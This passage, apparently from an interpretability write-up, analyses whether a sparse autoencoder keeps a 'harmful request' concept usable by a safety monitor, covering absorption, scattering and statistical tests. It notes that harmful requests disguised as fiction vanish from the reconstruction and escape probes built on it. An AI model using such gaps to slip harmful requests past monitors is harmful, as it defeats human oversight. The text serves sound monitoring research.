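Across harmful and harmless requests together, the reconstruction probe is right 86.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the activation probe. Three kinds of request survive almost intact and the fourth nearly disappears, but the averages make the damage look moderate and spread across the whole concept.

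The reconstruction loses the concept for requests disguised as fiction. A probe on the activations still detects these requests, one on the reconstruction doesn't, and the signal is in the error term. A probe on the error term isn't enough by itself to show that a concept was lost, because it also detects 40% of threats, for which the reconstruction keeps 95% of the difference.

Fraud and weapons survive in the reconstruction, but the "harmful request" latent misses most of them. To find out which latents carry the signal instead, the team can split up the reconstructed difference:

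$$\langle b, \Delta\hat x\rangle = \sum_i \Delta z_i\,\langle b, d_i\rangle ,$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in latent $i$'s average value between harmful and harmless requests.

| Kind of request | "Harmful request" latent | Largest other latent | All remaining latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Fraud | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Weapons | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

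For fraud, a single latent labelled "account access" supplies most of the difference, while the general latent barely activates. This is **absorption**, and the calculation resembles SAEBench's absorption measure but uses harmful intent instead of first letters. For weapons, the concept is **scattered** across at least 15 of the remaining latents, because each contributes at most 0.1.

The right fix depends on the test result. Adding the "account access" latent to the monitor would probably catch most of the fraud. Detecting weapons requests would require a probe on many latents. No probe on the code is likely to detect the requests disguised as fiction, so the team would have to monitor the model's activations directly or train a better SAE.

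With 100 requests of each kind, a recall of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, so the difference between 96% and 95% could easily be chance, while the drop to 12% is far too large to be. The test set should also include disguises that weren't in the probes' training data. In the Gemma 2 9B study of harmful intent, reconstruction barely affected the probe's performance on familiar prompts but reduced it much more on new ones.

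Even a share of 95% doesn't show that the SAE learned the concept, because a dictionary made of the coordinate axes would keep 100%. To claim that the "harmful request" latent is a real discovery, the team should compare it with the best latent from a frozen SAE. It should also check that the model uses the direction, for example by testing whether refusals change when the component along $b$ is removed from the latent's contribution.

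All of these tests need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in SAEBench, whose labelled concepts cover only a small part of what a language model represents. If the team had not thought of requests disguised as fiction, its table would have shown that the reconstruction kept 95% of harmful intent. The team could look for gaps without labels by finding the tokens where the reconstruction changes the model's predictions most. But someone would still have to work out what was missing, and the search would overlook absorption, which leaves the reconstruction and therefore the predictions almost unchanged.
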